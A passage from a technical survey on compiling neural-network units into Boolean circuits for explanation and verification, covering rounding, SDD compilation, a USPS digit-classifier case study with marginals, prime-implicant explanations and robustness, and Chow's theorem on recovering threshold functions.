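| unrounded | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 | A; B; A and B; all three | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 |
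| 10 | 10A + 8B − 10C ≥ 5 | the same four | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 |
| 1 | A − C ≥ 1 | A; A and B | 1, 1/2, 0 |

The first rounding changes every weight but leaves the function alone. The second loses B completely, and the marginals change with it.

A rounded unit could agree with the original on nearly every test image and still have different marginals, because test accuracy depends on a small number of real digit images, while the marginals depend on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, almost none of which look like digits. The experiment measured accuracy and diagram size, so it doesn't show how much rounding changed the marginals.

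Rounding is harmless if every possible sum lies far enough from the threshold, but this is hard to check. *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* (Kennedy, Kindo and Choi, 2023) proves that deciding whether any input brings a unit's sum within a given distance of its threshold is NP-complete.

### Training a unit to have a small diagram

Kennedy and colleagues choose whole-number weights from the start instead of rounding them afterwards, and they set a fixed limit on W. The O(nW) bound then guarantees a small OBDD. Minimising the squared error on the training data is NP-hard with both constraints, although neither alone would make the problem hard.

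They get around this by training the unit as a naive Bayes classifier, choosing the weights that make the observed data most likely. In their version, each input agrees with the class with a fixed probability, which is 50 per cent for a weight of 0, 73.1 per cent for a weight of 1 and 88.1 per cent for a weight of 2. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each weight and one for the bias, so a program can divide the budget step by step, starting with the bias and adding one input at a time. This takes O(nB²) time for n inputs and a budget of B.

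The worked example has 100 training cases, 25 of them positive. The first input agrees with the class in 66 cases and the second in 90. The best whole-number solution has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 and 2, whose absolute values sum to 4. Without the restriction to whole numbers, the bias and weights would be about −1.10, 0.66 and 2.20.

Naive Bayes often classifies less accurately than logistic regression, which trains the same kind of unit directly to predict the class. Kennedy and colleagues therefore also trained logistic regression models and used their method to find whole-number weights close to the learned ones. They tested this on pairs of digits from MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image. The resulting units were more accurate than those with truncated weights and had much smaller OBDDs.

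Whole-number weights also make it possible to recover some of the information a Boolean function leaves out, such as how far an input's sum is from the threshold. Because the construction tracks the running sum, a program can mark as true every end point within a chosen distance of the threshold, then count the inputs that reach those end points. For a unit that distinguishes 4 from 9, W was 179, and the average distance from the threshold over all 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs was 13.35.

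These experiments covered only single units. Kennedy and colleagues suggest replacing every unit of a trained network in the same way, but the compiled network would only approximate the original. Their method is thus more useful to someone who can choose the network than to someone who must explain an existing one.

### Stopping before the diagram is complete

For a large unit with unrounded weights, a partial result may be enough. An anytime algorithm can stop at any point and still return a usable result. Boyce and Choi (2025), in *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS*, apply this idea to single units. A presentation abstract, *Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDs* (2025), describes a compiler that produces inner and outer bounds while it runs. The inner bound is an OBDD that is true only on inputs where the unit fires, though it may miss some of them. The outer bound is true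 on all of those inputs and possibly on others. The bounds tighten as compilation proceeds.

Each pair of bounds also limits the marginals. Suppose a compiler has processed A and B in the example unit but not yet C. It has determined that the unit fires when both are on and stays off when both are off, but has not yet determined what happens when only one is on. The inner bound is "A and B", with two models, and the outer bound is "A or B", with six. The true model count, four, lies between them.

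The lowest possible marginal of A uses the inner count of models with A on, which is 2, and the outer count of models with A off, which is also 2, giving 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. The highest uses the outer count with A on, 4, and the inner count with A off, 0, giving 4/(4 + 0) = 1. The marginal therefore lies between 1/2 and 1, and its true value is 3/4. A lower limit above 1/2 would show that A is more likely than not to be on when the unit fires, even without the exact marginal.

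According to the abstract, this compiler can handle units with over a thousand inputs, while others handle dozens. The others are presumably compilers that don't round the weights, because Shi and colleagues had already compiled rounded units with 256 inputs, and Kennedy and colleagues' units had 784.

### From single units to a network

In a network, each unit's circuit takes the outputs of the circuits below it as its inputs. Connecting the circuits gives a correct circuit for the whole network, but counting on it is usually not easy. In the XOR network from the first section, for example, the first-layer units compute g = "x or y" and h = "x and y", and the third unit computes "g and not h". Within the third unit's own circuit, the and-gate is decomposable because g and h are different variables. Once the circuits are connected, both of the gate's inputs depend on x and y, so multiplying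 their counts no longer gives the correct count.

Shi and colleagues therefore compile the connected circuit again, from the bottom up. They start with an SDD for each network input and go through the gates in order, combining the SDDs of each gate's inputs with "and", "or" or negation. All the SDDs follow the same vtree. If x is on the left and y on the right, the steps for the XOR network are:

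1. g = (x and true) or (not x and y).
2. h = (x and y) or (not x and false).
3. Negating the subs of h gives not h = (x and not y) or (not x and true).
4. Joining g with not h leaves the primes x and "not x". For x, the subs true and "not y" combine to "not y". For "not x", the subs y and true combine to y.

The result is (x and not y) or (not x and y), an SDD for XOR with two models.

Along the way, the compiler also builds an SDD for each hidden unit as a function of the network's inputs. In the example, g has three models, two of which contain x, so the marginal of x is 2/3. The only model of h contains x, so the marginal of x for h is 1. In an image classifier, by the time the compiler reaches the output, it has an SDD over the pixels for every unit the output depends on. We can then answer Darwiche's question about the inputs that make a given unit fire by counting models on that unit's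 SDD, without further compilation.

Convolutional networks fit into this scheme easily. They slide small filters over the image, and each filter uses the same weights at every position, so its circuit is the same everywhere except for the names of its inputs. Many convolutional networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. When all values are 0 or 1, the largest is 1 exactly when at least one is 1, so max-pooling becomes an or-gate.

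This structure also explains why a network with 256 input pixels can be easier to compile exactly than a single unit with 256 inputs. A first-layer unit that covers a 3 × 3 patch has nine inputs, so its diagram has at most 57 nodes. Units in later layers may also have few immediate inputs, even if they depend on many pixels. Combining the circuits then becomes the difficult step.

### Replacing sigmoids with steps

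Networks with step activations are hard to train directly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the error, but small changes almost never affect the output of a step function. Shi et al. and Shih therefore trained their convolutional networks with sigmoid activations, then replaced the sigmoids with steps and kept the learned weights. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the sum z is 0.

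Replacing the sigmoid with a step does not by itself change an output unit's decision, because the step only rounds the sigmoid's value to 0 or 1. In a hidden unit, the replacement can change the decisions of the units above, because they receive different values from those they received in training. For example, if the hidden unit's sum is 0.1 for one image and −0.1 for another, the sigmoid passes on 0.525 and 0.475, which are almost the same, but the step passes on 1 and 0.

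When Tang and colleagues replaced the sigmoids in a convolutional network that classified digits as 0 or 1, its accuracy on test images fell from 99.73 per cent to 99.22 per cent. The two networks perform almost equally well on digit images but, as with rounding, they may not give the same output for every possible image.

Which network the circuit matches exactly therefore depends on how researchers prepared it for compilation. If they train with sigmoids, replace them with steps and compile the unrounded weights, the circuit exactly matches the step network. If they also round the weights, it exactly matches only the rounded step network. Shi and colleagues used the exact unit compiler in their digit case study, so its circuits involve the change of activation but no rounding. The marginals are exact if the step network is the one in use, but if the sigmoid network is in use, they describe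 a closely related substitute.

### Smaller diagrams through boosting

The compiler can combine the circuits of individual units more easily when those circuits are smaller. Tang and colleagues try to shrink them with boosting, a machine-learning method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones, which here are single inputs.

The algorithm starts with the unit's complete truth table and builds a diagram from the top down. In each layer, it tests one input at all undecided nodes, choosing the input most closely related to the unit's output. If the unit fires on all or none of the table rows that reach a node, that node becomes an end point. The algorithm merges nodes where the unit fires on similar shares of the rows. It adds layers until the diagram makes no errors.

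The diagram's size depends on the unit's margin ρ, which measures how clearly the unit separates the inputs on which it fires from the rest. With inputs written as −1 and +1 and weights scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, the margin is the smallest distance between any possible weighted sum and the threshold. Different weights can compute the same function, so ρ is defined using the weights that make this distance largest. For the example unit, ρ is 1/3. The diagram for a unit with n inputs has O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)) nodes, so a unit with a large margin gets a small diagram without any search for a good variable order. However, the algorithm reads the whole truth table, so its running time grows as 2ⁿ and the method is restricted to units with few immediate inputs.

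Tang and colleagues compared the methods on ten convolutional networks that distinguished 0 from 1. For the exact OBDDs, they tried 100 random variable orders and kept the smallest result. The network circuits built from these averaged 5,093 gates. Circuits from boosting averaged 3,226 gates and were smaller in all ten cases. OBDDs built from rounded weights gave circuits with 37,474 to 57,511 gates. One likely reason is that the table construction creates separate nodes for partial settings with different running sums, even when those settings have the same effect, and merging the nodes takes a further reduction step.

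A smaller diagram of this kind does not immediately make counting easier, because the algorithm may test the same input again in a later layer, which breaks decomposability. A program still has to convert the circuit into an SDD or another suitable form before it can calculate marginals.

### Compiling through a logical formula

Another route is to write the whole network as a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause joins literals with "or". Many existing programs can simplify such formulas or compile them into SDDs. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) uses this route for binarized networks, whose inputs and weights are all −1 or +1.

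In such a network, every weight has the same size, so a unit fires when enough of its inputs have the same sign as their weights. One of Bertossi and León's units has weights of −1, −1 and +1 and a bias of 0.16. It fires when at least two of these three conditions hold: x₁ is off, x₂ is off, x₃ is on. Bertossi and León build a formula for this by filling in a table step by step. At least t of the first k conditions hold if at least t of the first k − 1 do, or if at least t − 1 of them do and condition k also holds. This is the running-sum method with a count in place of the sum.

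The formulas of one layer then become the inputs of the next. Such encodings often add auxiliary variables to keep the formula short, but Bertossi and León avoid these variables because removing them later could destroy the circuit's determinism. Without them, the formulas can grow exponentially, so Bertossi and León simplify the formulas at every step with a SAT solver, a program that searches for models of a formula.

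Bertossi and León's test network had 13 binary inputs and 13 hidden units, and predicted whether house prices in a Californian district were above average. Converting it into a CNF formula with 2,391 clauses took 1.3 hours, but compiling the formula into a smooth d-DNNF with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. They call their conversion into CNF "rather naive" in a shorter paper, *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation* (2023).

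They used the circuit to calculate Shapley scores, which measure how much each input contributes to a particular decision. As the inputs' values are revealed one at a time, the expected output over all settings of the remaining inputs changes. An input's Shapley score is the change caused by revealing it, averaged over all possible orders. With uniform inputs, each expected output is the firing rate of the output unit with some inputs fixed, so the scores depend on the same kind of counts as the marginals.

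Calculating Shapley scores directly requires considering every subset of the inputs, but a smooth d-DNNF allows a polynomial-time algorithm. For 100 districts, this algorithm took 4.2 minutes, plus 1.3 hours to convert the network into a circuit, while the direct calculation on the network took 7.7 hours. The scores were identical. However, 13 inputs allow only 8,192 combinations, fewer than the circuit has nodes, so a program could have listed them all and obtained every model count and marginal immediately. The experiment shows that the method works and saves time on Shapley scores, but not that it can handle networks whose truth tables are too long to list.

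*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also uses the fact that units in binarized networks only count, but it encodes these counting conditions directly as decision diagrams. Brassart and Simon (2026) build reduced OBDDs for parts of a network instead of the whole.

### Learning the diagram from counterexamples

A program can also find the diagram without taking the network apart gate by gate. *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2019) adapts a method that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. OBDDs are closely related to these automata.

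The learner starts with a very simple OBDD as its guess. A SAT solver then searches for an input on which the guess and the network give different outputs. The solver takes both as CNF formulas, plus a condition that their outputs differ. If the solver finds such an input, the learner runs the network on further inputs to locate the faulty node, and splits that node in two. When the solver proves that no difference remains, the OBDD is exact. A diagram with N nodes over m variables takes N searches by the solver and about 6N² + N log m runs of the network, so the method works best when the final diagram is small.

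The search can also cover only part of the input space, such as all images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels. In his thesis, Shih did this for a convolutional network with 256 inputs that distinguished 0 from 8. He found that changing up to three pixels in one image of a 0 never caused a misclassification. He then allowed up to six changes, which gives about 378 billion images. The learner took 450 seconds to produce an OBDD with 1,469 nodes for this region, and counting over the diagram showed that the network classified 20,413,779 of the images, or 0.005 per cent, as an 8. The SAT solver's searches took most of the time. Larger regions need larger diagrams.

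Outside the chosen region, the OBDD may differ from the network in any way, so marginals calculated on it describe only images close to the starting image. The OBDD also represents only the network's output. Studying a hidden unit would require running the learner again with that unit's output as its target, whereas bottom-up compilation produces the hidden units' circuits in the process of building the output's circuit.

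## What did researchers see when they compiled a digit classifier?

A circuit compiled from a whole network covers every possible input, so researchers can use it to answer questions that they couldn't answer with any set of test images. Shi and colleagues compiled small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits from the USPS collection. They reduced each 16 × 16 image to pure black and white, and trained one of the networks to tell 0 from 1.

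This network has two convolutional layers and one output unit. The first filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and the second covers a 2 × 2 block of first-layer outputs. Both move two positions at a time (a stride of 2). The output unit takes the second layer's outputs as input and fires when the network classifies the image as a 1. The network classified 98.74 per cent of the test images correctly. Its SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and represents the network's output for each of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible images.

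The network's layout determines which pixels can affect its output. If the filters stay inside the image, the first has 7 × 7 positions and the second has 3 × 3, so the output unit has nine direct inputs. Each second-layer unit depends on a block of 5 × 5 pixels. The nine blocks cover 13 × 13 = 169 pixels, and the other 87, along two edges of the image, cannot affect the output. With one filter in each layer, training adjusts only 25 numbers: nine weights and a bias for the first filter, four weights and a bias for the second, and nine weights and a bias for the output unit.

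### The marginal grid

The published marginals are for the output unit. Shi and colleagues arranged them as a 16 × 16 grid in which each cell's colour shows how likely that pixel is to be white when the network outputs "1". All 2²⁵⁶ images count equally, so a pixel with no effect has a marginal of exactly 1/2.

In this grid, pixels near the centre are somewhat more likely to be white than black. That makes sense for a network that separates 1 from 0, because a handwritten 1 is a stroke through the middle of the image and a 0 usually has a hole there. The pattern is faint, partly because influence on the output is spread across many pixels, so Shi and colleagues rescaled the colours to make it visible. As a result, a reader can see which pixels have probabilities furthest from 1/2, but not how far from 1/2 they are.

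A second grid for the answer "0" would add little. If the network answers "1" on a share p of all images, the two marginals of any pixel satisfy

p × (marginal given "1") + (1 − p) × (marginal given "0") = 1/2,

because the pixel is white in half of all images. A pixel that is more likely than not to be white when the answer is "1" must be less likely than not to be white when the answer is "0", and p determines by how much.

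The grid is consistent with a network that detects a vertical stroke, but a network that only checked whether enough of the central pixels were white, in any arrangement, could produce much the same grid. Shi and colleagues used the circuit to answer other questions, and those answers were more specific.

### Which way each pixel pushes

A Boolean function is positively unate in an input if turning that input on never changes the output from 1 to 0, and negatively unate if doing so never changes the output from 0 to 1. The three-input unit from the earlier sections fires when at least two of the conditions "A is on", "B is on" and "C is off" hold, so it is positively unate in A and B and negatively unate in C. The XOR of x and y is unate in neither input, because turning x on changes the output from 0 to 1 when y is off and from 1 to 0 when y is on.

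The sign of each weight shows the direction in which a unit's immediate input can change its output, so no circuit is needed there. To test how a pixel affects the output unit, a program can take two copies of the SDD and set the pixel to black in the first and white in the second. It then searches for values of the remaining pixels that make the first copy give 1 and the second give 0. If there are none, the function is positively unate in that pixel. Swapping the two copies tests for negative unateness. If the function passes both tests, the pixel has no effect.

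Shi and colleagues displayed the results as a unateness grid, again for the output unit. The grid contained a block of pixels that the output ignored, which showed that the result at one second-layer filter position did not affect the network's answer. In the layout described above, each such position covers 5 × 5 pixels and shares a strip one pixel wide with each neighbour. Ignoring a corner position therefore disconnects 4 × 4 pixels from the output, and ignoring the central position disconnects 3 × 3.

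An input can have no effect on a unit's Boolean function even if its weight isn't zero. Suppose the three-input unit had a fourth input, D, with a weight of 0.3. The highest sum on which the original unit stays off is 0.10, and adding 0.3 gives 0.40, which is still below the threshold of 0.52. D could never make the unit fire, and since its weight is positive, it could never stop the unit from firing either. Someone reading the weights would think D had a modest influence, but the Boolean function doesn't depend on it. With a sigmoid activation, D would still shift the output slightly.

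The marginal grid alone cannot show which pixels the classifier ignores. The ignored pixels have marginals of exactly 1/2, but so do both inputs of XOR, which always affect its output. If a function is positively unate in a pixel and depends on it, the marginal must be above 1/2, because some images make the function output 1 only when the pixel is white, and none do so only when it is black. A marginal of exactly 1/2 therefore means that the pixel either has no effect or that turning it white switches the output on for some images and off for others. The unateness grid shows which.

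The layout also limits how complicated the unateness grid can be. Neighbouring 3 × 3 patches overlap by one row or column, so a pixel can belong to one, two or four of them. With one filter per layer, 64 of the 169 connected pixels belong to just one patch that leads to the output. Each of these has a single path through the network, and the signs of the three weights along that path determine whether turning the pixel on can only raise or only lower the output, so the output must be unate in all 64. Only the other 105 pixels have several paths, which may have opposite effects on the output.

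### Three pixels that guarantee a zero

Marginals and unateness describe the network's behaviour over all images. To explain its answer on a single image, Shi and colleagues used prime-implicant explanations, which Shih, Choi and Darwiche had introduced in 2018 for Bayesian network classifiers. An implicant of a function is a set of input values that guarantees an output of 1, whatever the other inputs are. It is prime if dropping any of those values removes the guarantee. A prime-implicant explanation of a positive decision is a prime implicant whose values all match the input. For a negative decision, the same definitions apply to the function's negation.

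The three-input unit has three prime implicants: "A on, B on", "A on, C off" and "B on, C off". Each one that agrees with the input explains why the unit fires. When A and B are on and C is off, all three agree, so there are three equally good explanations. When all three inputs are on, the only explanation is "A on, B on".

A program can find such a set of fixed pixels by freeing the pixels one at a time, and fixing a pixel again whenever a model count shows that the answer is no longer guaranteed. Freeing the pixels in a different order may lead to a smaller set.

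For one correctly classified image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found an explanation consisting of three white pixels out of 256. As long as these three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels look like. The researchers then built fooling images by keeping the three pixels white and changing the rest, which produced pictures that the network classified as a 0 but a person would not.

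This guarantee covers 2²⁵³ images, one eighth of all possible images. It also means that whenever the network answers "1", at least one of the three pixels must be black, and turning all three white changes the answer to "0". Every image that the network classifies as a 1 is therefore at most three pixels away from one that it classifies as a 0.

The marginal grid barely hints at such a rule. For example, a simpler network might answer "0" when these three pixels are all white and "1" otherwise. It would then answer "1" for seven of the eight settings of the three pixels, and each pixel is white in three of those seven. Each of the three would have a marginal of 3/7, or about 0.43, while all the other pixels would stay at 1/2. The rule completely determines the answer, but it would appear in the grid only as three slightly unusual cells, with nothing to show that they belong together.

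So few pixels may be able to decide the outcome because the patches overlap. In this layout a pixel can lie in four patches, so one white pixel with a large weight could fix the outputs of four first-layer units. Three such pixels could fix twelve, which might be enough to settle several of the output unit's nine inputs. The SDD proves that the guarantee holds, but finding out how would require examining the hidden units.

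Some explanations of the same kind are weaker because they hold only near a given image. Shih, who also worked on the USPS case study, computed such explanations for his network that distinguished 0 from 8. He used images of a 0, an 8 and a smile, which the network classified as an 8. For each image, he found a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the network's answer when at most five other pixels change. For the two digits, he also did this with up to six changes. Zhang and colleagues likewise computed prime-implicant explanations for a digit classifier within a limited region of inputs. The three-pixel explanation has no such limit because Shi and colleagues had compiled the network for all images.

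### Two networks with similar accuracy

The three-pixel result limits the number of changes needed to reverse one of the network's answers. Shi and colleagues studied this number directly. They define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of pixel flips that would change it, and the robustness of a network as the average of that number over all possible images.

Finding the robustness of one decision is hard for Boolean functions in general, but on an OBDD it takes time linear in the diagram's size. A program gives each edge a weight of 0 if it agrees with the image and 1 if it doesn't. The robustness is the smallest total weight of any path from the top of the diagram to the opposite answer, which the program can compute node by node from the bottom up.

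To compute the average number of flips, a program first builds a circuit that is true on all inputs where one flip is enough, then one for inputs that need two flips, and so on, and counts the models of each. For the three-input unit, one flip is enough on six of the eight inputs. The other two inputs, where all three conditions hold or none does, need two flips. The average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2)/8 = 1.25. Each step takes polynomial time in the size of the circuits involved, but the circuits may grow from step to step, so the whole calculation is not guaranteed to stay fast.

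Shi and colleagues applied this to two networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. The networks have the same layout and differ only in the random numbers their training started from.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Edges in the SDD | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would slightly prefer the first network, and would have no reason to suspect that changing its answers takes, on average, more than three times as many flips as changing the second network's.

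Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like random noise, so the average of 3.62 flips describes noise. Real digits could be much more robust than that, or less. The maximum is more useful because it holds for every image, including real digits. Flipping 13 or fewer well-chosen pixels is enough to reverse the second network's answer on any image. For the first network the limit is 27, and at least one image requires that many.

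The maximum robustness also gives a lower bound on how many pixels each network uses. If a function depends on only k pixels, flipping some of those k is always enough to change its output, so its robustness can't exceed k. The first network must therefore depend on at least 27 pixels and the second on at least 13. The second network's much smaller circuit is consistent with a simpler rule that uses fewer pixels, but doesn't prove it, since a function of many pixels can also have a small circuit.

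### Had the network learned what a digit is?

Shi and colleagues conclude that their network distinguishes 0s from 1s well but has not learned the concept of a digit. Their evidence varies in strength.

Fooling images that look like nothing in particular are weak evidence against the network. It has only two possible outputs, so it must classify noise as a 0 or a 1, and its training images provide no basis for choosing between them. Even a program that read every legible digit correctly would have to label the noise as one or the other if those were its only options. The same is true of Shih's smile, for which the only options were 0 and 8.

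If the three decisive pixels in any clearly written 1 are turned white, the network always answers "0". This changes at most three pixels, and most people would still see a 1 with a few specks. The result follows from the circuit and doesn't depend on how one treats noise. If having the concept of a 1 includes recognising one with a few specks, the network doesn't have it, and its 98.74 per cent accuracy only shows that such specks are rare in the test images.

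So the conclusion holds for this network, but it doesn't generalize very far. A network with about 25 adjustable numbers can represent little that resembles a concept. The comparison of the two networks for 1 and 2 also shows that a different random start can change a network's behaviour considerably. Another network with the same layout and accuracy might therefore have no three-pixel explanation, and finding out would require compiling it.

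The evidence for the conclusion comes from the prime-implicant explanation, and the marginals add almost nothing. The explanation covers every image that contains three particular white pixels, whereas the marginal grid is an average over images that are mostly noise.

### Marginals of hidden units

Darwiche asked his question about any neuron in the network, but Shi and colleagues published a grid of marginals only for the output unit. That grid shows which pixels are associated with the answer "1", but not what the hidden units respond to. No one appears to have published such marginals for hidden units, except possibly Choi and colleagues in their 2019 workshop paper.

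One reason may be that people usually want to explain the network's output. In *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), for example, compiling the neurons is a step towards a circuit for the whole network, from which a program can extract a formula for each class. The formula describes the network's answers, and obtaining it doesn't require knowing what the hidden units do.

Researchers describing individual units have tended to use rules instead of counts. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) rewrites the hidden units of binarized networks as exact if-then rules. One example unit has four inputs, each either −1 or +1, and fires when at least two of these conditions hold: the first input is +1, the second is +1, the third is −1, the fourth is +1. There are six ways to choose two conditions, so there are six rules, such as "if the first and second inputs are +1,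 the unit fires". These rules are the unit's prime implicants. The unit's marginals can be calculated by hand, but they describe it less completely. The unit fires on 11 of the 16 input settings, and each condition holds in seven of those 11. The marginal, the fraction of firing settings in which an input is +1, is therefore 7/11 for the first, second and fourth inputs and 4/11 for the third.

Six rules are easy to read, but the number can grow very quickly. A unit that fires when at least ten of its 20 inputs are on has 184,756 prime implicants, one for each choice of ten inputs, but only 20 marginals, all equal. In *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, Borowski and Choi use a best-first search that doesn't wait for the complete list of prime implicants. It builds on the result that, although extracting a unit's whole function is NP-hard in general, a program can produce the prime implicants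 one after another with only a polynomial delay between them.

Both sets of rules refer to a unit's immediate inputs, which are pixels in the first layer and the outputs of other units in the second. For a second-layer unit, a rule such as "if the first and second inputs are on" doesn't on its own show what the unit responds to in an image.

For the 0-versus-1 network, this gap would be easy to fill, even without a compiler. A first-layer unit depends on nine pixels, so its truth table has 512 rows. A second-layer unit depends on 25 pixels, so its table has about 33.6 million rows, which an ordinary computer can go through. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so all first-layer units have the same nine marginals relative to their own patches, and all second-layer units have the same 25. With one filter in each layer, 34 numbers would give the marginals of every hidden unit.

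## Do the marginals determine what a unit computes?

Marginals describe a unit well only if units that compute different functions have different marginals. For a unit's immediate inputs, the marginals and the model count together determine the function. Chow (1961), in *On the characterization of threshold functions*, proved that no other Boolean function has the same number of models as a threshold function and the same number of models in which each input is true. Researchers now call these n + 1 numbers the Chow parameters, although Tannenbaum proved the theorem at the same time (O'Donnell and Servedio, 2011, *The Chow Parameters Problem*). Dividing each input's number by the model count gives that input's marginal, so the model count and the marginals contain the same information as the Chow parameters.

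### Chow's theorem

In the three-input unit from the earlier sections, three of the four models contain A, three contain B and one contains C. The unit fires on the four inputs with the highest weighted sums, which are 2.10, 1.15, 1.05 and 0.95, while the next highest is 0.10. The top four add up to 5.25. The same total follows from the weights and the Chow parameters, without looking at individual models:

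3 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.95 − 1 × 1.05 = 5.25.

Another function with the same Chow parameters would also have four models whose weighted sums total 5.25. But any other four inputs include at least one with a sum of 0.10 or less in place of one with a sum of at least 0.95. Their total is therefore at most 5.25 − 0.95 + 0.10 = 4.40, so no other function has the same Chow parameters.

The general proof compares two functions directly. Let f be a threshold function and let s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ be its weighted sum minus the threshold. If s is exactly 0 for some input, lowering θ very slightly avoids this without changing f. Now let g be any Boolean function with the same Chow parameters as f, and add up

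(f(x) − g(x)) × s(x)

over all 2ⁿ inputs. There are two ways to work out this total.

- Grouping the terms by weight, wᵢ is multiplied by the number of models of f that contain input i minus the number of models of g that do. That difference is 0 for every input. The threshold θ is multiplied by the difference between the model counts, which is also 0. The total is therefore 0.
- Going through the inputs one at a time, an input on which f and g agree adds 0. If f is 1 and g is 0, then f − g is 1 and s is positive. If f is 0 and g is 1, then f − g is −1 and s is negative. Every disagreement therefore adds a positive amount.

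Positive amounts can't add up to 0, so there are no disagreements and g is the same function as f.

The proof uses the weights of f but assumes nothing about g, which could be the function a whole network computes. So if two different functions have the same Chow parameters, neither is a threshold function.

Chow also points out that the parameters directly give the signs and the order of the weights. An input with a marginal above 1/2 must have a positive weight, and one with a marginal below 1/2 must have a negative weight. If A has a higher marginal than B, A must have the larger weight. But a larger weight doesn't guarantee a higher marginal, as A and B in the example show.

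Someone who has compiled a unit already knows its weights, so the Chow parameters add no information. But units that compute the same function always have the same Chow parameters, even if their weights differ. Chow proposed using the parameters as labels for known threshold functions, and engineers later published tables that list weights for each label, for functions of up to eight inputs. Comparing ten numbers is enough to tell whether two 3 × 3 filters compute the same function.

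In general, the comparison has to include the model count and every marginal. The example unit and the unit that fires when at least two of A, B and C are on both have a model count of 4 and marginals of 3/4 for A and B. Only the marginal of C distinguishes them. It is 1/4 for the example unit and 3/4 for the other. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) studies how to find suitable weights when only some of the Chow parameters are available.

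### Recovering the weights

Chow's proof shows that only one function fits the parameters, but it doesn't show how to find that function. Engineers in the 1960s wanted a method because they needed to know whether a single threshold device could produce a given truth table, and with what weights. In voting theory, the same parameters measure each voter's power, so recovering weights from them means designing a voting system with a chosen distribution of power.

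An exact solution is probably out of reach for large units, because even checking proposed weights requires counting a unit's models, which is as hard as any counting problem of this kind. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) describes an exact method that takes time exponential in n. The method treats every row of the truth table as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and requires the table to have the right Chow parameters. For nine inputs, this gives 512 unknowns and only ten equations. Such a system would normally have many solutions, but here the unit's truth table is the only one, because Chow's proof also works when g takes fractional values.

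If a small share of wrong outputs is acceptable, the problem becomes much easier. O'Donnell and Servedio gave the first efficient algorithm, whose running time grows roughly with n² for any fixed error rate. It tries out many possible values for the most important weights, so its running time increases extremely fast as the allowed error shrinks. De and colleagues found a faster and simpler procedure. With inputs and outputs written as −1 and +1, it works as follows:

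1. Start with all weights and the bias at 0.
2. Calculate the weighted sum on randomly chosen inputs, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Use the results to estimate the Chow parameters of this clipped sum.
3. Change each weight by half the difference between the parameter it should produce and the estimate, and do the same for the bias.
4. Repeat until the differences are small, then use the sign of the sum as the output.

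If the given parameters have total error at most δ, the procedure stops after at most 1/(2δ²) rounds. Its first guess sets each weight to half the corresponding parameter. Researchers in the 1960s had already tried using Chow parameters as weights, but without proof that this worked.

### How much do small errors matter?

Two units that agree on almost every input have almost the same Chow parameters. The converse is less obvious. Two functions whose parameters differ slightly might still disagree on many inputs, which matters to anyone who estimates or rounds marginals.

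For units with whole-number weights, Chow's proof also limits how often f and g can disagree when their Chow parameters are close. The threshold can be set halfway between two whole numbers, so that every possible sum is at least 1/2 away from it. Each input on which f and g disagree then adds at least 1/2 to the total in the proof. If each Chow parameter, as a share of all 2ⁿ inputs, differs by at most δ between f and g, dividing the total by 2ⁿ shows that they disagree on a share of at most 2Wδ of inputs, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. Kennedy and colleagues' unit for distinguishing 4 from 9 had a W of 179. For this calculation to guarantee that another function agrees with it on 99 per cent of inputs, every parameter must match to within about 0.00003.

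With arbitrary real weights, many inputs can lie extremely close to the threshold. Disagreements on these inputs add almost nothing to the total, so the simple argument fails. O'Donnell and Servedio handle this by replacing the unit with a nearly identical one that has few such inputs. De and colleagues instead use geometry to show that if a large share of inputs lies very close to the threshold, some other linear equation holds exactly on nearly all of those inputs. They then repeat the argument on only the inputs that satisfy this equation. At each stage, either the disagreements have a noticeable effect on the Chow parameters or there is another equation. Every new equation at least halves the number of inputs that can satisfy them all, so after a limited number of stages too few inputs remain to contain the disagreements.

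The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the number of input variables. Two functions disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs if their Chow parameters differ in total by no more than about ε raised to the power log²(1/ε), up to constants in the exponent. This allowance shrinks faster than any fixed power of ε, and De and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. Nearly correct marginals therefore identify nearly the right unit, but the marginals may have to be very precise.

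### Different functions with the same marginals

Chow's theorem applies to every unit as a function of its immediate inputs. A unit in a later layer may not be a threshold function of the pixels, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee about the unit as a function of the pixels.

XOR and its negation, XNOR, which fires when both inputs or neither are on, each have two models out of four and marginals of 1/2. They give opposite outputs on every input but have identical Chow parameters. De and colleagues note that the same thing happens with parity (whether the number of inputs that are on is odd or even) for any two or more inputs.

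Simple visual patterns cause the same problem as parity, and they seem more likely things for an image classifier to compute. For example, suppose a patch of 2 × 2 pixels has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. One unit fires when one row is lit and the other is dark, and another unit fires when one column is lit and the other is dark.

| | Unit for rows | Unit for columns |
|---|---|---|
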